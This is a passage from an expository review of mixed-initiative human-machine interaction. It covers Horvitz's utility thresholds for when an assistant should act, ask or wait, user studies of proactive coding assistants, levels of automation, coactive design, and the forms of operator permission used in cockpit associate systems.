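| Does nothing | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The same formula works for each pair of neighbouring options. Compared with doing nothing, asking gains 0.45 if the operator has the goal and loses 0.20 if not, which gives a threshold of 0.20/0.65, or about 0.31. Compared with asking, acting gains 0.15 and loses 0.60, which gives a threshold of 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. The machine should wait below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.80, and act above 0.80. With these values, the spreadsheet program is almost exactly on the upper boundary, where offering the chart is about as good as drawing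 it.

The thresholds move with the situation. Horvitz notes that doing nothing becomes worse when a user who wants help is in a hurry, which lowers the threshold for acting. An unwanted action becomes worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises it. A larger screen lowers it again, because an unnecessary window covers less of the user's work. Changing some of the values in the example shows the size of these effects:

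| Situation | Changed values | Ask from | Act from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Operator in a hurry | If the operator has the goal: doing nothing 0.10, asking 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Operator concentrating on something else | If the operator does not have the goal: acting −0.40, asking 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Urgency mainly turns questions into actions, because waiting for an answer uses up time. Concentration mainly turns questions into silence. (The −0.40 falls outside Horvitz's scale, but only the differences between the values matter.)

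### Making wrong guesses cheap

Horvitz lists twelve principles for mixed-initiative interfaces, and several in effect change a term in this calculation. The first is that automation should offer real value over doing the job by hand. If it doesn't, b is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, so the machine should almost never act.

Another principle is to limit the harm from poor guesses, for example by letting the user dismiss an offer with a natural gesture. In the two-option example, if easy dismissal cuts the loss from an unwanted action from 0.8 to 0.2, the threshold for acting falls from 0.57 to 0.25. A machine that makes mediocre guesses can then help quite often, because its mistakes do little harm.

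Horvitz also wants users to be able to start the service directly, which moves the threshold the other way, so the machine takes the initiative less often. If a single click brings up the draft appointment, an operator who wants one loses little when the machine does nothing. Raising the value of doing nothing when the operator wants the appointment from 0.4 to 0.7 raises the threshold from 0.57 to 0.73.

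The machine can also do less when it is less certain. If LookOut could not find a specific date and time in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Even when the guess was wrong, the calendar often opened near the right date.

### What an interruption costs

The loss c includes the harm done by interrupting the operator, which is hard to measure because most of it comes after the interruption ends. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that software developers spend considerable time after an interruption rebuilding their understanding of what they were doing. This delay, known as resumption lag, brings errors and frustration.

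Designers can use time as a practical unit for both the benefit and the harm of an offer of help. Suppose an offer saves the operator 60 seconds when it is welcome and takes 20 seconds to recover from when it is not. The system should then make the offer only if the probability that it is welcome is above 20/80, or 0.25. If the operator is deep in a difficult problem and needs three minutes to recover, the threshold rises to 180/240, or 0.75. Measuring only time leaves out annoyance and the mistakes that people make after an interruption.

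The studies that Pu and colleagues draw on found that interruptions disrupt people less when their mental workload is low or when they are between subtasks. A desktop program cannot measure workload directly, so it has to rely on signs such as typing, pauses and finished pieces of work.

LookOut timed its offers of help by estimating how long a user would spend reading a message. Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on messages before opening the calendar themselves. The time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve, levelling off for very long messages. LookOut used this relationship to set the delay before an offer, and could adjust the delay for an individual user by monitoring how that person worked. This method estimates when the user is probably ready, but it does not measure the harm of interrupting too early.

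More recent models include several separate penalties. In *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that offer help unasked, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) subtract one penalty for interrupting and another for asking, and treat the operator's attention and workload as hidden quantities that the agent must estimate. The machine's own work can also interfere with the operator's. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher running her main experiments at nine in the evening. The agent notices that some supporting experiments are missing but waits to run them until she is asleep, when they will not compete for her attention or for the same processors.

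### Waiting for evidence, and for answers

Horvitz's calculation compares the options at a single moment, but a machine that stays silent now can still act later. Tang and colleagues call the benefit of keeping this possibility open the option value of waiting. In the original example, when the probability of the goal is 0.5, asking is worth 0.725, acting 0.5 and doing nothing 0.6. Suppose the operator's next few actions will show for certain whether the goal is present, and the delay reduces the value by 0.05. Waiting, then acting only if the goal is present, is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.85, which is more than asking. Real evidence is rarely so conclusive, but a machine that doesn't account for upcoming evidence will interrupt too often.

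In their survey, Tang and colleagues also divide the machine's options more finely than Horvitz did, into staying silent, asking, assisting and acting. Assisting means giving information, a suggestion or a draft that the operator can reject, and acting means using tools or changing something outside the conversation. They treat permission as a requirement separate from the calculation, so the agent may choose only among actions it has verified permission to take, however likely the operator is to approve of others.

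A system that asks questions must also handle getting no reply. When a user ignored a question from LookOut, its animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer before disappearing if the user was more likely to want the service or showed signs of thinking.

In collaborative control, an approach to remotely operated robots that Fong, Thorpe and Baur developed, the robot asks the human questions and carries on if no answer comes. The human can advise the robot without having to steer it continuously. A moving robot may have to act before it gets an answer, so each question needs a safe default. For example, a robot that cannot tell tall grass from a rock might ask the operator which it is, and drive round the obstacle if it gets no reply. If its default were to drive straight on, asking would offer little protection when the operator was busy.

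The machine should also act or stay silent more often, rather than ask, when the operator seldom replies. Suppose the operator in the earlier example answers only half the time, and the machine does nothing when there is no answer. If the operator has the goal, the value of asking falls from 0.85 to 0.625, halfway to the 0.40 value of doing nothing. If the operator doesn't have the goal, the value of asking stays at 0.60, because the question interrupts either way. The range in which the machine should ask shrinks from 0.31 to 0.80 down to about 0.47 to 0.62.

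### When people welcome unrequested help

A long pause is an obvious sign that someone is stuck. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested it as a trigger for help with 66 people, who each solved five sliding-block puzzles online. One group of 22 had no help, another could press a button for it, and the third got it automatically after a period of inactivity, whose length they set before each puzzle. In both groups with help, an algorithm made the next few moves of the shortest solution. Participants started each puzzle with $3 and lost one cent per second and five cents for each move the machine made. Their bonus was the average amount they had left.

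All three groups got about equally far. The button and timer groups also ended with similar amounts of money and used similar amounts of help. The timer group rated the help as more useful, at 5.0 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.097). It became statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often participants used help or how far they got, and the type of help could have influenced both. The researchers chose a sample size to detect large effects, so they may have missed smaller differences in performance. The ratings give only weak support to the idea that people prefer help that starts by itself.

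In this task, a long pause often meant that the participant was about to want help. In the button group, the pause before a request for help was longer, on average, than 92 per cent of that participant's pauses between moves in the same puzzle.

In programming, inactivity can be a misleading sign of low workload. Pu and colleagues built a programming assistant on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, that offered help after 30 seconds without activity, among other triggers. Participants said that when they were inactive for a long time, they were usually thinking through a design or a problem, and they preferred to try it themselves before getting help.

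The 18 computer science students in this study each completed three programming tasks with three versions of the assistant. One responded only to requests, one also took the initiative, and one took the initiative while showing what it was doing with a visible cursor and conversations attached to lines of code. The students took about 35 seconds to take in each response from the first version and 19 to 20 seconds with the other two. But they did not finish the tasks any faster with those two, and they found them more disruptive. Average disruption ratings on a seven-point scale were 1.6 for the version that only responded, 4.6 for the one that took the initiative and 3.8 for the one with the visible cursor. The last two ratings did not differ significantly, so the evidence that the extra display reduced disruption comes mostly from participants' comments.

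Of 398 unrequested interventions, students took up 53 per cent, ignored or missed 35 per cent and found 12 per cent disruptive. They took them up most often after pasting in several lines of code (73 per cent), writing a comment in the code (69 per cent) or running the program (67 per cent). Good timing did not make up for unhelpful content. Finishing a block of code marks a boundary between subtasks, as pasting and running do, but students ignored about half of the interventions made then, many of which only acknowledged the work and asked whether they needed anything else.

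Professional developers showed a similar pattern in their ordinary work. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unrequested suggestions on code quality to a commercial programming environment, which 15 developers used for five working days. After a developer committed changes, meaning saved finished work to the project's history, the assistant offered to review them. Developers took up 52 per cent of the 155 offers. The assistant made another 39 offers after developers had rejected an AI edit. They took up only 31 per cent of those and actively dismissed 62 per cent, and one developer compared them to advertisements.

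If taking up an offer shows that the developer wanted it, these rates give a rough estimate of p. With the values in the earlier example, an offer after a commit is well inside the range for asking, while an offer after a rejected edit is on the edge of the range for staying silent. But taking up an offer meant only opening the suggestions, and just 27 per cent of participants rated them as reliable. Developers also responded faster to unrequested suggestions than to requested ones, in 45 seconds on average against 101, but the timing stopped when they accepted or copied the code, so it excludes time spent on rejected suggestions or on repairing bad ones later.

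The strongest evidence that unrequested suggestions improve performance comes from *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Sixty-five students spent 20 minutes programming with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions unasked. Their code passed 12 to 18 per cent more test cases with the latter, depending on the version. However, these versions could also see the user's code, which the ordinary assistant could not, so some of the improvement may come from that access. One participant preferred the assistant that made suggestions because it had more context.

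The comparison between the three versions avoids this problem. Two of them waited at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions, and 80 and 90 per cent of their users preferred them to the ordinary assistant. The third waited only 5 seconds, showed up to five suggestions at a time instead of three, and lacked some of the instructions that shaped the suggestions. Only 47 per cent of its users preferred it, although their code also passed more tests. An assistant can evidently improve people's results while annoying them so much that they would rather not use it. A designer who measured only test results would underestimate how much interruptions bother users.

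### Clarifying questions

With AI agents, the uncertainty is often about what a request means. Tang and colleagues count a clarifying question as taking the initiative if the agent could have gone ahead on an assumption and the answer changes what it does next. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the user replied, asking only delays the task.

For the earlier request to tidy up a folder, suppose that doing what the user meant is worth 1, sorting the files when the user wanted the old ones deleted is worth 0.6, and deleting them when the user wanted sorting is worth −1. If the agent is 90 per cent sure the user wants sorting, sorting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.96, so asking could add at most 0.04. If it is 90 per cent sure the user wants deletion, deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1, or 0.8, so asking could add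 up to 0.2. The agent is equally sure in both cases, but the most it could gain by asking is five times as large when it is about to delete.

Whether a language model learns to ask depends partly on how much weight its training gives to later turns. A question makes the current reply less useful in order to make a later one better. The model in Tang and colleagues' survey includes a discount factor between 0 and 1, which reduces the weight of a reward at each step into the future. Suppose asking a question lowers the reward for the current reply by 0.1 and raises the reward for the next by 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, asking gains 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.08, but with a factor of 0.3 it loses 0.04. Training that scored each reply on its own would teach the model to guess instead of ask.

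Even a justified question may be unwelcome. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, a language model checked whether developers' requests lacked context or contained inconsistent references, and offered further guidance when it found a request ambiguous. Developers took up 46 per cent of the 35 offers, dismissed 23 per cent and ignored the rest. One developer was surprised that "simplify" had not been enough for the AI to work with.

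### Where the numbers come from

Somebody has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that choosing a threshold implies a judgement about utilities, even if nobody writes it down. A threshold of 0.25, for example, means accepting up to three unwanted actions for each wanted one. An operator can probably judge this ratio more easily than a number for each outcome, but operators still disagree. In the study by Kuo and colleagues, some developers wanted a review after every commit, while another found it annoying to keep dismissing the offers.

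The probabilities also need to be calibrated, which means that the operator has the goal in about 80 per cent of the cases to which the machine gives a probability of 0.8. Small errors near a threshold do little harm, because the options on either side are worth almost the same there. Large errors do more harm. If the machine gives a probability of 0.85 when the true figure is 0.60, it acts, which is worth 0.60 in the original example, when asking would have been worth 0.75.

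LookOut's training set shows how such an error could arise. Half of its messages were relevant to the calendar, but suppose that only one in ten is relevant in a user's own mail. A classifier that still assumes half are relevant might give a message a probability of 0.80, or odds of four to one. Correcting for the real proportion divides these odds by nine, and the probability falls to 0.31. In the worked example, this moves the message from near the threshold for acting to near the threshold for staying silent. LookOut kept learning from its user's mail, which may have corrected such errors over time, but Horvitz does not report how accurate its probabilities were.

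Newer systems use records of activity to learn when to step in. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), for instance, proposes learning this from a graph of the user's activity, along with what information the agent should receive. It is hard to tell which past moments were good times to step in. Someone who ignores an offer may not want it, may be busy, or may not have noticed it. In the pilot sessions of Kuo and colleagues, developers often rejected suggestions because they were moving to another task, not because they disapproved of the suggestions. Tang and colleagues therefore warn that neither accuracy on recorded data nor the rate at which users accept offers shows whether an agent helps. Measuring that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had stayed silent.

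A more basic objection is that people may not know what they need. Kaur, Lyu and Shah argue in *Position* (2026) that existing agents, including mixed-initiative ones, choose actions within a predefined description of the task. If that description leaves out something important, even well-calibrated probabilities apply only to the incomplete task. Asking may not help either, because a user who has never thought of a security risk cannot say whether she wants protection from it.

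The calculation can still be correct, but the meaning of p is ambiguous. LookOut estimated whether the user would want the calendar, and it could check that estimate against what the user did next. A machine could instead estimate whether the operator would benefit from help, including help the operator had not thought of. This is often closer to what matters, but the operator's immediate behaviour is a poor test of it.

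Kaur and colleagues argue from theory and do not measure how often the problem occurs, but there are signs of it in the programming studies. Participants in Chen and colleagues' study said that the assistant raised things they had not known to ask about, and 18 of the 69 suggestions they formally accepted were ideas for new functions. Kaur and colleagues want the strength of an intervention to depend on how well the agent understands the situation, and do not conclude that agents should intervene more freely. They borrow a rule from research on initiative at work, which holds that taking the initiative does the most good when others can still correct the mistakes. An agent that suspects a gap in the operator's plan can therefore point it out on fairly weak evidence, but needs much better evidence to change the plan.

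## How tasks are divided between operator and machine

The choice between acting, asking and waiting arises at each step. Designers must also handle task allocation, assigning each active task to the operator, the machine or both. For example, when a helicopter crew sights enemy vehicles, it must send a short message called a spot report. The copilot could write and send it, the machine could do so alone, or the machine could draft it for the copilot to approve.

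### What people and machines each do better

Research on task allocation began with air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on future air navigation that included a list of eleven statements about the strengths of people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list and defends it.

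| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
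| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Fitts and his nine co-authors were more cautious. They warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do, and noted that cost, training and maintaining human skills might also matter. The warning was justified, since computers now store far more than anyone can remember. Even so, a 1997 review that de Winter and Dodou cite found that the list and its variants were still the most widely used technique for allocating tasks.

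The list does not help assign a task that both parties do well, or that neither does. It also compares people and machines in general, but an operator's spare capacity can change from minute to minute. In 1994 William Rouse asked why a task should belong strictly to one performer when either could do it acceptably. His question suggests dynamic allocation, in which the division of tasks changes as the work proceeds.

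### Levels and stages of automation

A task can also be partly automated. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and produced a scale of ten levels between manual and automatic control. The version below paraphrases the one in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

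| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the operator decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the operator approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
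| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator |

The operator makes the final decision up to level 5. If the operator is too busy to respond, the machine doesn't act at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 up, the machine decides, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator finds out afterwards.

*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this ten-level scale to classify 36 data analysis systems whose developers called them mixed-initiative. Only five of the levels were in use. Twenty of the systems offered the analyst a few options, and the most automated ones acted and then informed the analyst. A higher level was not always an improvement. Voyager, a program for exploring data, chose every detail of a chart, while its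 successor, Voyager 2, filled in only part of the design and let the analyst edit the rest.

A single level of automation can hide a lot of variation within a task. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separated four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. The following arrangement for a spot report is an invented example.

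| Stage | Level | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 7 | The sensors search for vehicles on their own and display what they find |
| Analysing it | 4 | The machine suggests what kind of vehicles they are, and the copilot accepts or corrects this |
| Choosing what to do | 1 | The copilot decides whether to report the sighting, and when |
| Acting | 5 | The machine formats and transmits the report once the copilot approves it |

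The scale's wording fits choosing and acting better than gathering and analysing, so the numbers in the first two rows are approximate. But the table lets designers discuss each stage separately. They might automate the search heavily, because sensors don't tire, and leave the choice to the copilot, because a radio message could give away the helicopter's position. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging such designs first by their effects on the operator, including workload and loss of skill, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

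### Separating intelligence from autonomy

The ten levels describe how much a machine may do on its own, but not how much it knows. Victor Riley's 1989 model of mixed-initiative systems treats the two separately. In this model, as Monadjemi and colleagues explain it, an operator and a machine act on the world to reach a shared goal. The machine's intelligence is the relevant knowledge it has, and its autonomy is its authority to act. Riley wanted to help designers decide when and how much to automate, at a time when the dangers of relying too much on automation had become clear.

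A machine's knowledge and its authority to act can vary independently. A household fuse has full autonomy to cut off a circuit but no information about what the circuit powers. A route planner may have detailed data on terrain, fuel and missile sites but no authority to change the aircraft's course. Designers can therefore give a machine more knowledge without more authority, which is less risky than giving it more authority without the knowledge to use it well.

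The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had sophisticated sensors, communications and targeting equipment, but each system served a single function and did not explicitly account for the crew's goals. Miller used Riley's terms to class these systems as assistants or slaves rather than associates. Another set of programs connected them to a model of the crew's tasks, and the equipment and programs together made up the associate.

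### How the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate allocated tasks

The helicopter system was designed to calculate a division of tasks during flight. Before a mission, a designer recorded which combinations of people and automation the pilots would accept for each task. In Miller's example, the pilots might approve three combinations for the spot report: the copilot alone, automation with the copilot's final approval, or automation alone. They could also mark one as strongly preferred. The system could choose only from the approved combinations.

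Whenever the set of active tasks in the Task Network changed, the system worked out a new arrangement for the cockpit:

1. It chose one of the approved combinations for each task.
2. It looked up what information the pilots would need for their part of each task, and chose how to present it. This meant choosing both a form, such as a map symbol or a tone, and a channel, such as a particular screen. The most important tasks had first claim on the displays.
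3. It estimated each pilot's workload under this arrangement.
4. It scored the whole arrangement, combining the workload estimate with penalties for violated preferences. These covered matters such as departing from what the pilots expected, leaving out information they needed, or making the displays unstable.

If there was time, the system revised its choices and scored the new arrangement. When time ran out, it sent the best one it had found to the cockpit. A better arrangement might still exist, but in combat, getting a reasonable answer quickly can matter more than finding the best one.

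As an example with invented scores, suppose a copilot already has a workload of 50 points, and the system must keep it at or below 80. Two tasks then become active, a spot report and a sensor scan. The report adds 30 points if the copilot does it alone, 10 if the copilot only approves a draft, and none if the machine sends it alone. The scan adds 35 points if the copilot does it and 15 if the copilot only checks the results. The crew prefers to do both tasks by hand, so the more automated options carry penalties.

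| Spot report | Sensor scan | Copilot's workload | Preference penalty | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | Copilot alone | 115 | 0 | No |
| Copilot alone | Machine, copilot checks | 95 | 10 | No |
| Machine drafts, copilot approves | Copilot alone | 95 | 5 | No |
| Machine drafts, copilot approves | Machine, copilot checks | 75 | 15 | Yes |
| Machine alone | Copilot alone | 85 | 25 | No |
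| Machine alone | Machine, copilot checks | 65 | 35 | Yes |

In both arrangements within the limit, the machine does the scan and the copilot checks it. They differ only in how the report is sent. If the score is workload plus penalties, and lower is better, having the copilot approve a draft scores 90 and letting the machine send the report alone scores 100.

The draft also takes up screen space. Suppose its usual position covers part of the threat map, which adds a penalty of 12. Approval now scores 102, so the machine would send the report without the copilot's approval. The system then tries putting the draft on a side screen, where the penalty is only 3. This lowers the score to 93, so the system asks the copilot to approve the report.

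If time had run out after the first pass, the machine would have sent the report without approval merely because of a window's position. To prevent this, a crew that considers automatic sending unacceptable should leave it off the list of approved combinations, because a penalty of any size can be outweighed. To set the scores, somebody must also decide how many points of workload a violated preference is worth, which is as much a judgement as choosing the utilities in Horvitz's calculation.

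Miller reports no test of this way of dividing tasks. The 1998 simulator trials included the automatic choice of display pages and symbols, but the developers had left out task allocation for lack of time and money. The pilots' opinions of the displays are therefore no evidence that they would have accepted the machine's division of the work.

### Scales for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have begun to write their own scales. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) both include the scale but describe its two highest levels slightly differently, and the table combines their accounts.

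| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request or makes suggestions, and acts only when told to or given approval | Plans and directs the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans with the user and carries out its own share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the planning and the work over long periods | Gives preferences and feedback, but may have no way to take over directly |
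| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or a specified risk | Clears the obstacle or approves the step |
| 5. Observer | Makes all the decisions | Monitors |

"Operator" here means only a user who directs the agent closely, a narrower sense than the word has in cockpit research.

Feng and colleagues show that the same agent can work at different levels of autonomy. They imagine an agent with a fixed model and a fixed set of tools that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 1, the user opens a search engine and the agent suggests queries. At level 2, the user hands the reading and summarising to the agent but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis. At level 3, the agent draws up the whole plan, and a user who wants to see the research questions before any data analysis has to ask it to change the plan.

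Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, and that a more capable agent need not be more autonomous. Riley also separates intelligence from autonomy, but uses the word "autonomy" differently. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent that can use only a calculator runs in the background without supervision. They would call it highly autonomous because its user is not involved. In Riley's terms it has little autonomy because it has the power to do almost nothing.

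Initiative does not have a separate place on this scale. A level 1 agent may volunteer suggestions all day, or it may wait until the user calls it. Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, treats autonomy and initiative as two dimensions. Autonomy is the scope of the task the agent receives, and initiative is whether it waits for the user or starts by itself. Together they give four patterns:

| | Waits for the user | Starts by itself |
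|---|---|---|
| **Narrow task** | Instruction: the user refines a request over several prompts | Assistance: agents in a text editor comment on claims in the user's latest changes |
| **Broad task** | Delegation: agents extract and analyse information from a set of papers, and the user checks some of the results | Co-creation: agents look for themes in a body of material, and the user revises them |

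Weiss recommends instruction when the user's knowledge is still hard to put into words, and delegation once the task is well understood and self-contained. The patterns assume a user expert enough to judge the output. Weiss illustrates them with sample workflows but does not test whether they improve the work.

The ten-level scale also implies that more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* and proposes measuring the two separately and aiming for high levels of both. For example, a digital camera can set focus and exposure automatically while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

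A company could also measure how much of its work it has automated by rating each task's level of automation. An AI developer might report, for example, that its agents led a quarter of its research tasks. If people still supervised those tasks, the figure would not mean that a quarter of the research ran without human involvement.

The figure would also depend on who made the ratings, which are difficult even for people. When pairs of researchers in the review by Monadjemi and colleagues labelled the same systems, they agreed on between 45 and 74 per cent of the labels either had used, depending on the attribute, and then settled their differences by discussion. If the developer's own models made the ratings, they might be biased in judging work done by the same family of models. A constant bias would distort a single month's figure more than the change between two months, but outside raters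 would need to check a sample of the work to find out whether there was any bias and whether it was constant.

### Starting from interdependence

Every method so far assumes that designers can divide the work and then decide who does each part. In a 2002 paper that de Winter and Dodou quote, Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected this "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". They objected to the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. In their view, automation creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. They wanted developers to ask how to make automated systems work well in a team, rather than who does what.

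A copilot who writes the spot report, for example, has to look closely at the vehicles to describe them. If the machine drafts the report, the copilot has to check the draft instead and may look at the vehicles less carefully. The allocation example counted this checking as 10 points of workload but did not account for what the copilot no longer notices.

This objection is strong against the literal use of Fitts's list but weaker against Parasuraman and colleagues, who wrote that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Their method asks designers to consider those changes when choosing a level of automation. But it still starts from the functions to be automated, and designers may discover the new coordination work only after they have divided the old tasks.

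Coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for robots and software agents, starts from how the parties depend on each other. In a 2011 article, Johnson, Hoffman, Jonker and colleagues argued that levels of autonomy are an incomplete and insufficient model for designing complex human-machine teams. They extended the criticism to adaptive automation and mixed-initiative interaction, which they argued also rely on the idea of levels.

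A designer who follows this approach looks at each part of the task and asks who can do it, who could help, and what they would need from each other. Some dependence is unavoidable, as when only the copilot can recognise a vehicle that the sensors have misidentified. Some is optional but useful, as when the machine could send the report alone but would make fewer mistakes if the copilot glanced at it. The answers lead to three requirements, which apply to both parties:

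- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's state and of what the other knows about the task. The copilot can see which vehicles are in the draft and how certain the identification is, and the machine has a record of which vehicles the copilot has checked.
- Predictability: each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them. If the draft always appears after the sensor scan, the copilot can finish looking outside first.
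- Directability: each party can influence what the other does. The copilot can hold the report back or remove a vehicle from it, and the machine can direct the copilot's attention to a doubtful identification.

An arrangement can meet all three requirements at quite different levels of automation. Two systems at level 5 of the ten-level scale can also differ greatly. One may show the copilot only an "approve" button, while the other lets the copilot compare the draft with the sensor picture and correct a single line. Only the second gives the copilot a reasonable chance of finding a mistake.

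Coactive design still requires the designer to ask, as Fitts did, what each party can do. The designer must also work out how the parties can support each other. This takes more work than assigning a level of automation, because the designer has to analyse interdependence afresh for each task and team.

Defenders of lists and levels value this simplicity. De Winter and Dodou argue that Fitts's list should be judged as a scientific theory, which has to capture the main pattern without including every influence. They see that pattern as automation making sense where the machine outperforms the person. They point out that the more detailed methods proposed since tend to cover narrow applications, and that many have been tested only in laboratories. Their argument supports the list more as an explanation of why people automate than as a guide for designing a particular cockpit.

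Levels also give people outside the design team a common vocabulary. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses Feng and colleagues' scale to determine how strictly an organisation should govern an agent, and cites the levels of driving automation as an example of a scale that supports regulation. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) relates its own five levels to ranges on Sheridan and Verplank's scale so readers can compare them. Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue certificates stating an agent's level of autonomy. A regulator or buyer could use such a certificate without knowing how the user and the agent coordinate each task.

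Some researchers also expected levels to predict how well people would perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is happening and can step in more easily. David Kaber, who co-wrote that study, later questioned the assumptions behind such models in the opening paper of a journal's special issue, described in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. In a reply, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of his criticism of the evidence. They accepted that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and called for research on the problems that designers of real operating environments face.

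## Who may change the division of tasks

A division of tasks that works well now can be wrong a minute later, so someone has to change it while the work goes on. For the associate to be subordinate in practice, the operator must be able to forbid a change in advance, refuse it at the time and undo it afterwards.

An off switch gives the operator some of this power, but Miller and Dorneich considered it a coarse remedy. A pilot who turned the system off because he disliked how it rearranged one display would lose its help with everything else. They also suggested finer controls that would let the operator authorise a change before it took effect, receive notice of pending and completed changes, or quickly restore the previous display.

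These controls mattered because the pilots in most associate projects were conservative, mistrustful and averse to risk. But Miller and Dorneich also thought that an operator must give up some control to save work. A machine saves a pilot very little effort if the pilot decides every detail of what it does. The designer can only choose which decisions the operator gives up, and on what terms.

### Forms of permission

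The terms differ mainly in when the operator decides and what happens if the operator is too busy to respond.

| Form of permission | When the operator decides | If the operator does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation in advance | Before the mission | The machine acts once the agreed conditions arise |
| Consent | Immediately before the action | The machine does nothing |
| Veto | Between the machine's announcement and the action | The machine acts |
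| Report afterwards | After the action | The action stands |

In the simulated flight to the Harz mountains, the computer needed the pilot's consent for the detour but released the flares without asking, since a missile may leave no time for a question. In associate projects, pilots usually specified before takeoff what the system could do and how independently.

Before a mission, a pilot has time to think but cannot foresee everything. For example, a pilot might authorise the system to release flares against any missile, then find during the mission that the aircraft must stay hidden and that flares would reveal its position. An authorisation given in advance therefore needs conditions, and the pilot needs a quick way to withdraw it.

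The choice between consent and veto depends on how often the operator is too busy to respond and how much harm a wrong action would do. Suppose the machine makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are good, and the operator has time to look at 70 per cent of them and recognises every bad one. If the machine needs consent, it carries out 63 good proposals and no bad ones. If it acts unless vetoed, it carries out all 90 good proposals and 3 bad ones. The veto arrangement adds 27 good actions and 3 bad ones, so it is better only if a bad action does less than nine times as much harm as a good one does good.

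An operator can veto an action only if the countdown leaves enough time to notice the message and judge it. If that takes eight seconds, a six-second countdown provides no veto, but the display may still make it look as if the operator agreed to the action.

Reporting afterwards works best for actions that the operator can reverse. A pilot can restore an earlier map in a second but cannot recall a radio message that an enemy has intercepted. A report of an irreversible action can still help the operator deal with the consequences.

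### Contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit

Britain's Cognitive Cockpit project turned these forms of permission into a six-level scheme that pilots could use in flight. Taylor, Brown and Dickson (2002) describe the scheme, called PACT for "pilot authorisation and control of tasks", in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*.

| Level | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Commanded | Nothing | Has full authority and does the task |
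| 1. At call | Advises if the pilot asks | Has full authority |
| 2. Advisory | Advises without being asked | Accepts the advice or not |
| 3. In support | Advises, then acts if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
| 4. Direct support | Advises, then acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Can revoke the action |
| 5. Automatic | Acts alone | Can interrupt |

The designers wanted a small number of levels that pilots could understand and control easily. They named the middle four after the army's terms for the support one unit gives another. Consent corresponds to level 3 and veto to level 4.

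Each setting is a contract between the pilot and the computer, an idea borrowed from aircrew language in air defence. The pilot keeps authority over the task and delegates the work. A contract covers a single task or a group of related tasks, so the computer can be fully automatic for one task and silent on another.

The pilot can set the levels as personal defaults, choose them during flight planning, or change them in the air by voice, touch screen or buttons on the throttle and stick. The computer can also change a level by itself, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to.

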